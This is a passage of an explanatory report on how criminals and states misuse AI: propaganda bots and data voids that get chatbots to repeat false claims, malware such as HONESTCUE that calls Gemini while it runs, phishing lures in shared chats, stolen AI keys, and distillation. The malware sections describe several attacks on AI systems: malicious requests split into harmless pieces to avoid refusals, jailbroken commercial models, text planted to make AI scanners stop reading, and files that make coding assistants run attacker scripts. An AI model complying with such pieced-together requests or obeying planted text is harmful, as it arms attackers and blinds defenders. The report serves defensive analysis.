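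The largest figures come from Telegram. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) examined pro-Russian bots in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, investigators found 3,634 automated accounts that posted more than 316,000 comments over five months in channels tied to those areas. The busiest posted over 1,000 a day. These figures show that somebody invested in the network, but not how many residents read the comments or whether any changed their minds.

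The comments may nevertheless matter more there than the same number would elsewhere. DFRLab points out that Russia has blocked Ukrainian television and forced residents onto Russian telecom providers, so many depend on Telegram for news from neighbouring regions. People have less reason to doubt a claim when they can't easily check it and see hundreds of apparent neighbours agreeing with it. The effect would depend more on Russia's restrictions than on the AI.

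BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence* notes that it is also hard to show that a campaign changed what people do, since a voter who has seen a fake video may have already held the same opinion. BISI is more worried about many small distortions that gradually erode trust in institutions, which would be even harder to trace to any one campaign.

A large volume of propaganda could also reach people indirectly, through other AI models. Bret Schafer of the Alliance for Securing Democracy expects few low-quality AI-generated publications to find a sizeable audience, but fears that chatbots and search engines will repeat what they contain. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on subjects that mainstream media hardly cover. When a model searches for such a subject, it may find only sites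 that propagandists have made. Each model gave 128 answers, and in about 70% of them it repeated contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that share its positions.

That rate applies to questions chosen because they lacked reliable coverage, and it would probably be much lower for ordinary news. But if a chatbot repeats a claim from an article that almost nobody has opened, counting the article's readers will also underestimate its influence.

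## HONESTCUE and other malware that calls an AI model while it runs

HONESTCUE is a malware family that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) first saw in September 2025. It sends requests to Gemini from the computer it is running on, turns the answer into a program and runs it. In most of the cases so far, a person typed a question to an AI model and read the answer, but HONESTCUE doesn't need a person to do this. Hackers also used AI to help make the COINBAIT phishing kit and the decoy code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, but they did so before the attacks began.

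### How HONESTCUE works

HONESTCUE exists to get another piece of malware onto a computer and start it. Its own file lacks the part that does this, so it obtains that part from Gemini:

1. HONESTCUE sends the Gemini API a request that its author wrote in advance. The request is for a short program in C#, a common programming language.
2. Gemini returns the program's source code as text.
3. HONESTCUE passes the text to a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler belongs to .NET, a legitimate Microsoft platform.
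4. HONESTCUE runs the result directly in the computer's memory.
5. This new program, the "second stage", downloads the final malware and starts it.

In some cases the final malware was stored on the file servers of Discord, a chat service. GTIG doesn't say what that malware was meant to do, or how HONESTCUE would have reached a victim's computer.

GTIG published three of the requests. One is for a program that displays a greeting. Another is for a program that downloads a file, saves it and starts it, and the third is for one that does the same without saving anything. None of them mentions an attack, and GTIG thinks anyone who saw such a request on its own would be unlikely to consider it malicious. A program that updates a computer game also has to download a file and start it. HONESTCUE's version is harmful because of the file it downloads, which Gemini never receives.

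UNC795's programmers could get Gemini's help with malware by asking about one harmless piece at a time. HONESTCUE's developer designed the malware to split the work the same way, so every copy sends Gemini only the harmless piece.

### What file scanners and network monitors can see

Antivirus software traditionally checks a file before it runs, looking for signatures (sequences known from earlier malware) and suspicious instructions. In an ordinary downloader, the software can find the instructions that fetch and start another program. HONESTCUE's file contains a paragraph of English instead of those instructions, along with code that contacts Gemini and compiles the answer.

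The missing instructions arrive later and exist only in memory, so there is no second file to scan. They also disappear when the computer shuts down, which makes the attack harder to investigate. Because a model rarely writes a program the same way twice, a signature based on one version may not match the next.

One of the published requests is for a program that saves the final malware as a temporary file, although GTIG writes that HONESTCUE's approach leaves no payload on the disk. In that version, an antivirus program can still examine the final malware.

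Network monitoring may not flag HONESTCUE either. Many companies block addresses with a bad reputation and look closely at unfamiliar ones, but HONESTCUE contacts Google and may then contact Discord, as many innocent programs do. The connection to Gemini is encrypted, so unless the company decrypts its employees' traffic, monitoring shows where the request went but not what was in it. A company could block the Gemini API altogether, but that would break any of its own software that uses it.

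Defenders do better if they also look at which program makes the connection. Contacting Gemini, compiling code and then downloading a file from Discord are each ordinary steps on a programmer's computer, but it is unusual for an unknown program to do all three on an accountant's laptop.

GTIG says HONESTCUE was "likely" designed to undermine both kinds of detection, but doesn't report how often antivirus products missed it. The design doesn't need AI, since malware can fetch code from any popular website and run it in memory. HONESTCUE's request is fixed, so its author could have sent it to Gemini once before the attack and stored the encrypted answer in the malware. Sending the request during the attack means that the malware contacts a reputable address and gets code that varies somewhat, but also that it can't work without Gemini.

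### Who was probably behind it

GTIG could not link HONESTCUE to any activity it already tracked. It suspects that one person or a small group developed the malware and was probably still testing a proof of concept.

The samples had a consistent architecture but differed in many small ways, as successive drafts of the same program would. They came from a single submitter on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. GTIG thinks this person may have been testing whether the products recognised the malware. A security researcher or a victim might also upload a suspicious file, but would be much less likely to have a series of drafts. The request for a greeting also fits a program still in development, because it would be useless in an attack but is what a programmer would try first to check the connection to Gemini.

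GTIG also cites the use of Discord to test the malware's delivery, and Discord bots submitted by the same person, as signs that the author had limited technical skill. Capable criminals also use Discord, because companies tend to trust it, so this is weaker evidence than the uploads to VirusTotal. VirusTotal shares samples with security companies, so an author who tests malware there risks exposing it before the first attack.

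GTIG mentions no victims. HONESTCUE may therefore never have done anything except run on its author's own computers.

### Four ways to use a model during an attack

GTIG described two other programs of this kind, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, in November 2025 and a third, PROMPTSPY, in May 2026. They use AI models for quite different purposes.

| Malware | What it requests from the model | Model | Real victims |
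|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A new version of its own code | Gemini 1.5 Flash | None reported; it could not yet compromise a device |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Windows commands for collecting information and documents | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | APT28 used it against Ukraine; no number given |
| HONESTCUE | A component that downloads and starts other malware | Gemini, version not stated | None reported |
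| PROMPTSPY | The next tap or swipe on an Android screen | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None reported by GTIG |

PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in early June 2025, is a script that shows the user a fake installer while it runs. It was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code and to save the new version where Windows would start it automatically. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour to keep antivirus software looking for an outdated version.

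The program was plainly unfinished. Its developer had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new, though the program still recorded Gemini's answers in a log file. It also limited its calls to Gemini. GTIG doesn't attribute PROMPTFLUX to a group, but the file names imitated ordinary software that people in any country or industry might install, which suggests a financial motive.

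Attackers used PROMPTSTEAL in real operations. It posed as an image generator and guided the user through making an image. In the background, it sent two requests to the AI model Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models. The first was for commands to list details of the computer and its network, and the second was for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files into a single folder. PROMPTSTEAL ran whatever Qwen returned without checking it, then sent the results to the attackers.

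APT28 has plenty of programmers who could write these commands in a few minutes. Leaving the commands out of the file may have made PROMPTSTEAL harder to recognise, and HONESTCUE's design could achieve no more than that. Later samples of PROMPTSTEAL hid their code better and contacted the attackers in a different way, so the group evidently thought the program worth keeping.

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor discovered by the security company ESET, uses the model for a task that would be harder to do in advance. It abuses an Android feature that lets apps for disabled people read the screen and press buttons for the user. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that the malware turns the visible screen into a structured description and sends it to Gemini with a goal. Gemini returns an action and a screen position, and the malware simulates a tap or swipe there.

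Researchers first noticed PROMPTSPY using Gemini to navigate the phone's menus and pin itself in the list of recent apps, which helps it stay active. GTIG then found that this goal comes from a separate routine rather than the fixed request. It concluded that the developers probably wanted to use the same mechanism for other tasks, though it doesn't describe an attack in which they did.

Many of PROMPTSPY's dangerous features don't depend on Gemini. It can record the PIN or pattern that unlocks the phone and replay it later. If the owner tries to remove the app, PROMPTSPY puts an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that taps have no effect.

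The instructions PROMPTSPY needs from Gemini depend on the victim's phone. Manufacturers arrange menus differently and button labels vary by language, so a program with fixed instructions would often tap in the wrong place. HONESTCUE and PROMPTSTEAL send the same requests wherever they run, so their developers could have stored the answers in the malware.

*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a later example, VOLTA, in which a language model is even more useful. VOLTA steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, then deletes itself. It uses language models to profile each victim and rank the person's most valuable assets, which helps a thief with data from thousands of computers decide which to look at first. A simple rule can find every wallet, but it would probably miss that a victim manages a company's payroll.

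### GTIG's second description of HONESTCUE

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that HONESTCUE receives C# code and does not use the model to update itself. But in May, GTIG wrote that the malware requests techniques for obfuscating VBScript, a Windows scripting language, so that it can modify itself.

The May sentence is probably an editing mistake. It repeats almost word for word what GTIG wrote in November about PROMPTFLUX, which really is a VBScript program designed to modify itself. A table in the May report lists HONESTCUE under "Evasion Payload Generation" and PROMPTFLUX under "Dynamic Modification", which agrees with the February account. HONESTCUE's author could have produced a new version since then, but GTIG doesn't mention a new version and presents the sentence as a reminder of its earlier reports. The February description is also much more detailed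 and includes examples of the requests, so it is the better source.

### Weaknesses of the design

Malware that calls a model online stops working properly when it can't reach the model. HONESTCUE, for example, can't get its second stage if the computer is offline or a company firewall blocks the Gemini API. Attackers could avoid this by including a model in the malware, but useful models are large. The Qwen model that PROMPTSTEAL used has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At the common two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes. Even strong compression leaves about 16 gigabytes, far more than most attackers could put on an office computer unnoticed.

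QUIETVAULT, which GTIG also described in November 2025, steals credentials for GitHub and NPM, two services for programmers. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. This only works on people who have such tools, but programmers often do. GTIG had seen QUIETVAULT used in real operations.

The API key is another weak point. Google can revoke it, and if all copies of the malware share one key, they all lose access at once. GTIG reports that Google disabled the assets involved with PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. Defenders can already block the server that controls ordinary malware, so an attacker who adds a model adds a second point of failure, run by a company that is looking for such attackers.

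Attackers have found several ways to make a revoked key less costly:

- PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access tokens, so the provider first has to notice that a customer's token is in the wrong hands.
- PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys while it is running, without having to infect the phone again.
- CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that Cisco's research team Talos made public in September 2026, uses several providers. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and reports that the program can carry on without one of them.

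A model's answers are also unpredictable. HONESTCUE needs only source code, and a sentence of introduction could keep it from compiling. The developers of these programs evidently knew this, since they ask the model for code or commands alone. PROMPTSPY's request includes rules meant to keep Gemini from inventing things that aren't on the screen.

The security company Arctic Wolf found malware samples in which AI-written code did not run at all, and thinks attackers revise such code until it works. They can do that if they generate the code before an attack. When malware receives faulty code while running on a victim's computer, nobody is there to correct the code, although the malware may be able to send the request again.

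PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant would be most affected by this, because each version has to produce the next. The new code must contain a working fake installer, API key and instructions for the following rewrite. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, a copy would have a 79% chance of still working after a day and an 18% chance after a week. HONESTCUE avoids the problem by starting from the same fixed request each time, so one bad answer doesn't affect the next.

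PROMPTFLUX requests the latest stable release of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so it won't fail when Google retires a particular release. But a newer release may answer differently or refuse, and the malware's developer can't test for that before the release comes out.

### Searching for keys and prompts

Malware authors who use a model this way usually have to put an API key and a prompt in the program, and defenders can search for both. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, did so in *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025). Keys from the large AI companies contain recognisable character sequences, so a search can find files that contain one. This produces thousands of results, nearly all of them harmless, because careless programmers also leave keys in their software.

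SentinelLABS therefore also searched for prompts, and used a language model to judge which looked malicious. One program it found, MalTerminal, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, or code for controlling a computer remotely. MalTerminal relied on a service that OpenAI had shut down by early 2024, so it was older than any of the programs GTIG described. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

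Analysts can also use a prompt to work out what malware is for. GTIG inferred from PROMPTSTEAL's requests which information and documents the program was meant to collect, even though the commands were not in the file. HONESTCUE's requests reveal less about its purpose, but they would still make good signatures because the exact wording of a long request is unlikely to appear in other software.

Malware developers can encrypt the prompt to defeat such a search, and some probably will, but they still have to send it to the provider in a form the model can read. A provider that has obtained one sample could search the requests it receives for the same text and find other copies of the malware, along with the accounts that pay for their requests. GTIG doesn't say whether Google did this with HONESTCUE.

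In September 2026, Talos made this kind of search easier for others by releasing CAIRN, a toolkit for finding, classifying and tracking malware that uses AI (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). The toolkit has the same name as the agent framework that an attacker used in the US aerospace sector. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes the toolkit as open source, so attackers can study it too.

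Some malware contains prompts meant for defenders' AI systems rather than the attacker's own model. FRUITSHELL, another program on GTIG's November 2025 list, includes text intended to mislead AI systems that examine it. It gives an intruder remote control of a computer and had appeared in real operations. According to the Beers with Talos podcast *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, Fetterman has also come across malware that tries to persuade AI analysis tools to leave it alone. Such text may instead help defenders identify the malware, because a legitimate remote-control program would have no reason to include it.

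### The dispute over its importance

Google described its 2025 findings in different ways. In the November report, GTIG wrote that adversaries "are deploying" new AI-enabled malware in active operations. In a shorter announcement the same day, Google (2025) wrote that they were "experimenting with" AI-enabled operations. In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Joyce wrote that they were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, then described a shift from experimentation to wider use.

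The differences matter because the evidence supports the word "deploying" for PROMPTSTEAL but not for PROMPTFLUX. The shorter announcement said hackers were using malware that can "change its code on the fly", which fits only PROMPTFLUX, whose author had switched that function off. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), made an even stronger claim.

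Other security researchers were unimpressed. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that even simple, signature-based antivirus products could detect all five families, and that none of them required defenders to do anything new. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, told the site that malware had progressed painfully slowly during more than three years of enthusiasm for generative AI. Marcus Hutchins, who became known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, criticised PROMPTFLUX in particular for its request to Gemini, which GTIG had called "highly specific". He objected that the request relied on Gemini being able to work out how to evade antivirus software without guidance, and that nothing ensured the new code would work.

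In *AI Malware*, the security company Recorded Future says it thinks most such malware is at an early stage and still relies heavily on people and conventional tools. It accuses vendors of rushing to present narrow proofs of concept as the first AI attacks. Recorded Future is a vendor too, but its description fits HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX well.

GTIG addresses this kind of criticism in its own reports, where it presents the programs as signs of what may come. In February it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from AI-enabled malware, and expected more experiments. That position is sensible, and the critics mostly objected to the more dramatic claims around it. CPO Magazine considered the November findings a game changer if sophisticated attackers were now adopting these abilities. One such group, APT28, already had, but it used the model to write commands that it could have written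 itself. Even a skilled group's adoption therefore doesn't prove that the method is very useful.

By autumn 2026 the experiments had become more ambitious. Paganini (2026), in *CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that asks four AI models what to do next*, reports that CLOSEDQUORUM has its four models vote on its next action and needs no human operator. Voting may help with unpredictable answers as well as revoked keys, because the other models can outvote one that makes a mistake, but it doesn't help if the models make the same mistake.

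Researchers have built a prototype worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another) that uses AI to make decisions human hackers usually make. According to *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026), the worm is cheap and needs no human guidance, though not all the experts were alarmed. Conventional worms exploit flaws their creators chose beforehand, so installing the right patch stops them. A worm that can look for another way in would be harder to stop.

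Unlike HONESTCUE, these programs let a model make decisions that depend on what the malware finds, so they are better candidates for the change that Google announced in 2025. This doesn't show that they work well outside a laboratory. As the Talos podcast points out, establishing that takes more investigation than finding a model's name in the code.

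## How criminals used AI services for fake help pages, phishing sites and resold access

The February report also describes criminals who profited from AI services without putting a model in their malware. They published chatbot conversations containing false computer advice, made a phishing site with an AI coding service, sold access to commercial models that they claimed to have built themselves, and traded in stolen accounts. Relying on legitimate companies' services made these schemes cheaper or more believable, but it also gave those companies a chance to stop them.

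### False repair advice in shared chats

ClickFix is an established trick in which attackers persuade people to infect their own computers by pasting in a command. UNC1069 did much the same when it supplied commands to repair the sound in its fake Zoom call. In a campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) first saw in early December 2025, the instructions appeared in real chatbot conversations:

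1. The attacker wrote a command that would download and install malware.
2. The attacker got a chatbot to write a guide to a common task, such as freeing disk space, with this command as the solution.
3. The attacker used the chatbot's sharing feature to publish the conversation under a link. GTIG found such conversations on ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok.
4. The attacker bought advertisements for the link or led people to it in some other way.
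5. The victim copied the command into the terminal, a window for typed commands, and ran it.

On Macs, this installed ATOMIC, also known as AMOS, which steals browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from the Desktop and Documents folders. According to the security company Sophos, ATOMIC has appeared in public reports since at least April 2023, so only the delivery method was new. GTIG also found lures for Windows but doesn't name the malware they installed.

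Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reconstructs one infection from 5 December. The victim searched Google for a way to clear disk space, opened a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results and ran the command it contained. A script then asked for the computer's password, checked it in the background and used it to take full control. If the malware found either of two popular wallet programs, it replaced the program with a copy that asked for the owner's recovery phrase, a list of words that lets anyone who has it restore the wallet and take the money.

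People learn to check a page's web address before they trust it. In this case, the address really was chatgpt.com, but anyone can publish a conversation there, much as anyone can upload a video to YouTube. A company's web filter can't easily block the address because employees use it too, and the same problem arises with HONESTCUE's requests to Gemini. However, only the instructions were on chatgpt.com. In the case Huntress investigated, the command fetched the malware from an ordinary website the attacker controlled, which a filter could still block.

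The Mac showed no warning. Huntress explains that Gatekeeper, Apple's check on downloaded programs, does not inspect commands that a user pastes into the terminal.

Kaspersky (2025) found a variant aimed at people who wanted to install Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The attackers had cut the shared conversation down to the installation steps, so it looked like an ordinary guide. Kaspersky and GTIG both call the technique a form of ClickFix. Huntress says its own case was not ClickFix, but the disagreement is mostly about the name, because Huntress associates the term with fake tests that ask visitors to prove they are human.

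The accounts also differ on how victims reached the conversations, which affects who could have stopped the campaign. Huntress blamed manipulated search rankings, while Kaspersky found paid Google advertisements. In *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025), The Eclectic Light Company reports that it repeated the disk-space search and found the ChatGPT link at the top of Google's sponsored results. Huntress noted that the links appeared above the ordinary results, which also suggests advertising. If the attackers did pay for that position, Google could have refused to sell it to them.

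GTIG wrote that it was working with Google's advertising and Safe Browsing teams to block the content and restrict promotion of such conversations, but the practice continued. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* described Google advertisements that led people looking for the Claude app to shared conversations on Claude.ai. AI companies can delete such conversations, though attackers can quickly make new ones. Kaspersky advises users to paste a suspicious command into a separate AI tool and ask what it does before running it.

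GTIG gives no number of victims for the campaign.

### COINBAIT

COINBAIT, which GTIG identified in November 2025, is a phishing kit, a ready-made fake website for collecting people's login details. It imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange, which GTIG doesn't name, though the kit's name suggests Coinbase. The kit recorded passwords, and messages in its code also mention recovery phrases. Other messages refer to an administrator who approves or redirects a visitor's session, so the criminals could probably intervene while a victim was using the site.

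GTIG concluded that the makers used Lovable AI, a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. The code contained a component called lovableSupabase, which connects to the database service Supabase, and the site loaded its images from lovable.app. The images alone would be weak evidence, because a website can load images from almost anywhere, but a human programmer would have little reason to give a component that name.

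GTIG's other evidence suggests the use of AI in general rather than Lovable in particular. The kit was an elaborate modern web application, but skilled programmers also build those. It contained wordy messages describing each step, including the recording of stolen passwords. Programmers write such messages to find errors, but a thief has good reason to delete them before using the site. Like the comments that labelled CANFAIL's decoy code, they look like model output that nobody cleaned up. None of this shows how much of the kit Lovable wrote or how long a person would have needed to build it.

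GTIG had high confidence that part of the COINBAIT activity overlapped with that of UNC5356, a financially motivated group, because they shared infrastructure, including domains that GTIG had already attributed to the group. UNC5356 uses text messages and phone calls to deceive customers of banks, cryptocurrency companies and other popular businesses. But GTIG also had some evidence that several unrelated groups were using COINBAIT as a service, so UNC5356 may have been a customer, and other COINBAIT sites wouldn't necessarily belong to it.

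Lovable, an AI website builder, lets these criminals make a convincing site with little programming, and hosting the site there can help it get past filters that trust Lovable's domain. The criminals also put their phishing domains behind Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, to hide the addresses of their own servers.

Each of these services could cut the criminals off. If Supabase closed the database, the site would lose the place where it stored passwords. GTIG doesn't report whether any of the companies acted. It advises organisations to look for traffic to services like Supabase that comes from newly registered or uncategorised websites. This would also flag many honest start-ups, so a match is a better reason to investigate than to block.

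### Xanthorox

An advertisement for Xanthorox described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware, ransomware and phishing material by itself. GTIG found that it used several commercial AI products, including Gemini, rather than a custom model. The seller had jailbroken these products, or bypassed their safeguards, and combined them with four open-source programs: Crush, Hexstrike AI, LibreChat-AI and Open WebUI. APT31 had also mentioned Hexstrike to Gemini.

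GTIG took this as an example of criminals' difficulty in developing their own models. That is plausible, since training a capable model takes expert staff and a great deal of computing power. But a criminal who wants a private model can instead download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The seller of Xanthorox still used commercial models, at the risk of losing access to them, presumably because they were better or easier to run. The case therefore doesn't show that criminals had no alternative to commercial models.

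Buyers' requests went to AI companies that look for criminals, instead of staying on a private server as the advertisement promised. GTIG doesn't report how well the service worked or how many people paid for it.

Google disabled all the accounts and developer projects it had linked to Xanthorox. This can interrupt a service that depends on Gemini, but the seller can switch to another company's model or get new keys.

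### The market for stolen keys

A stolen API key is useful to such a seller because the owner pays for the requests and the provider sees the owner's account. Thieves can get keys in several ways:

- Programmers publish them by accident. According to The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026), a scan of 7.25 million public projects on Gitee, a code-sharing site, found that many working credentials, including keys for DeepSeek and OpenAI.
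- Infostealers such as ATOMIC copy them from infected computers. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) adds that stolen data also includes session tokens, which let a thief use an account without logging in. Mitchell reports that some infostealers now search the settings files of AI coding assistants, where keys may be stored as plain text.
- Attackers break into gateways, programs that let users reach several AI models through one connection. GTIG named One API and New API, which are popular with people whose governments restrict AI services. Some installations still had their default passwords.

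Stolen credentials often stop working, so sellers have to check which are still valid. GTIG found an exposed server with a system called Recon that could check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, some of them for AI services, according to CyberInsider.

Average marketplace prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, Mitchell reports. Resellers offer hijacked access at 40 to 60% below the retail price, according to Techzine, a technology news site. They can afford the discount because they don't pay for the computing. A reseller who sells $10,000 worth of requests at half price earns $5,000, and the victim is billed $10,000. Techzine cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that a victim's costs can exceed $100,000 a day.

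The requests can also come very quickly. Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Even an owner who checks the bill daily would notice far too late. A fixed spending limit on each key would work better because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

Resellers offer cheap access by using up free trial credits as well as through stolen keys, as Kirk (2026) explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, and some hackers create accounts in bulk to get around bans. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that advertised its use of bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. The service's operator can read every customer's prompts, so criminals who buy access to hide from an AI company may be exposing their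 plans to another criminal.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, so a single installation may hold keys for several AI companies. In late March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM and other software projects, including Trivy, which scans software for security flaws.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that TeamPCP gained access through compromised packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and through malicious changes it proposed to GitHub projects. TeamPCP then planted SANDCLOCK, which stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems developers use to build software. This method reaches many organisations at once because they install the software themselves and have reason to trust it.

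GTIG wrote that the incident "could lead to considerable exposure of AI API secrets", but it did not say how many AI keys TeamPCP took. It described the group making money through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. In September, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reported that TeamPCP was also collecting credentials for AI tools and selling them to other criminals. Nothing published shows that the credentials it sold included keys from LiteLLM.

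In April, TeamPCP started using DUSTMAKER, a successor to SANDCLOCK. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes GTIG as saying that DUSTMAKER's techniques against AI tools are new. DUSTMAKER hides files in folders that AI coding assistants read, with settings that make the assistants run the attackers' scripts. Its code also begins with remarks about nuclear and biological weapons. GTIG thinks these are meant to make AI security scanners refuse to read further and miss the malicious code below.

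Digital signatures don't reliably stop the group either. Lojo (2026) explains in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* that DUSTMAKER steals tokens that let it publish altered packages with valid proof of where they were built. Developers can still limit the damage by giving each system only the keys it needs and replacing any that might have leaked.

In October, attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key to steal GitHub tokens and publish another malicious package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attack was possible because nobody had revoked the key, and it may have been unrelated to TeamPCP's attack in March.

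### AI workloads on a victim's cloud account

An attacker who gets into a company's cloud account can turn on new AI services as well as use its existing keys. In an April 2026 intrusion that GTIG described in September, the attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to enter the victim's cloud environment. Mitchell reports that the attacker then switched on AI services, installed tools for reaching models and started new virtual machines. Lojo adds that some of the installed software ran AI agents.

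The attacker also requested a higher quota for graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker set up powerful machines with these chips, while Mitchell and Lojo mention only the request. Mitchell says the attacker wanted the chips to keep unauthorised AI workloads running, but none of the three says what those workloads were for or how much they cost the victim.

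The quota request was a good opportunity to stop the attack, because a cloud provider could ask the customer to confirm an unusual request through a separate channel before granting it. Once the machines are running, revoking the token isn't enough. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) notes that resetting a password doesn't remove workloads an intruder has already created, so the victim also has to look for unfamiliar servers and scheduled jobs.

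Ticong's article describes UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group that GTIG suspects of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. Many months earlier, the seller of Xanthorox had falsely advertised a self-hosted AI. UNC6508's victims include universities and medical research centres, which already use so much computing power that an extra model may not stand out. An AI company can't close an account or read prompts when the model runs on a victim's machines, so only the victim and its cloud provider can notice it.

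## Attempts to copy Gemini by collecting its answers

The February report from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) covers distillation attacks first. In these attacks, someone trains a model on another model's answers. The report describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The companies and researchers GTIG blamed asked Gemini questions and tried to get more of its reasoning than Google normally shows, which did not require breaking into Google's systems.

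Distillation is a standard technique that Google Cloud offers to customers. GTIG calls it an attack when someone uses it on Gemini without permission.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from examples that another (the teacher) provides. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, so AI companies often distil their own large models.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a teacher has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and knows only three tokens, which it scores as follows: Canberra 6, Sydney 3 and kangaroo 0. The probability of token i is

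pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, Canberra gets 95.0%, Sydney 4.7% and kangaroo 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, the probabilities are "softer": 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

An ordinary training example would show the student only that "Canberra" is correct. The softened probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than kangaroo. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used both kinds of information in one loss, a number that training makes as small as possible:

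Loss = (1 − λ) · [−log q(correct token)] + λ · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The term in square brackets is small when the student gives the correct token a high probability. The sum compares the teacher's softened probabilities p with the student's softened probabilities q. It is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the comparison counts. The factor T² keeps a high temperature from making the comparison's effect on the student too weak.

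Someone who sees only Gemini's text can't calculate that comparison, because the text doesn't include the probabilities. But they can still take an existing model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training, on pairs of questions and Gemini's answers. The loss for one pair is

Loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is token number t of Gemini's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the answer so far. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 50%, but only 0.11 at 90%. Training reduces the loss, which makes the student more likely to write what Gemini wrote.

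With unlimited data, both methods would give the student the same probabilities as the teacher, since the text-only loss, averaged over very many answers, is smallest when the two match. But one answer contains much less information than a full set of probabilities. Someone who asks once about Australia's capital will almost certainly get "Canberra" and learn nothing about how likely the model was to answer "Sydney". "Kangaroo" would come up about once in 400 answers. This is one reason copying a model through its text takes so many examples.

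A teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had Claude do this using a list of criteria. The grades can then guide reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well.

### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works out an answer. Suppose a teacher model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer, 467, gives the student model only a token or two to learn from, and the student could memorise it without learning the method. A trace would show that there are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, and that the 66 multiples of both have been counted twice and must be subtracted once. The student has to predict each of these steps, which also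 solve the problem for other numbers. If the teacher leaves out the subtraction at first and then corrects the mistake, the trace also gives the student an example of checking its work.

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, therefore describes such reasoning as a prime target. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that, in an Anthropic experiment, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer of the 500 problems. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security.

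Both companies were explaining why they hide the traces, so they had an interest in this result. There is also no reported score for the student before training or after training on answers alone. The student may already have been good at programming, in which case much of the 71.8% had nothing to do with Claude.

### The campaign of 100,000 prompts

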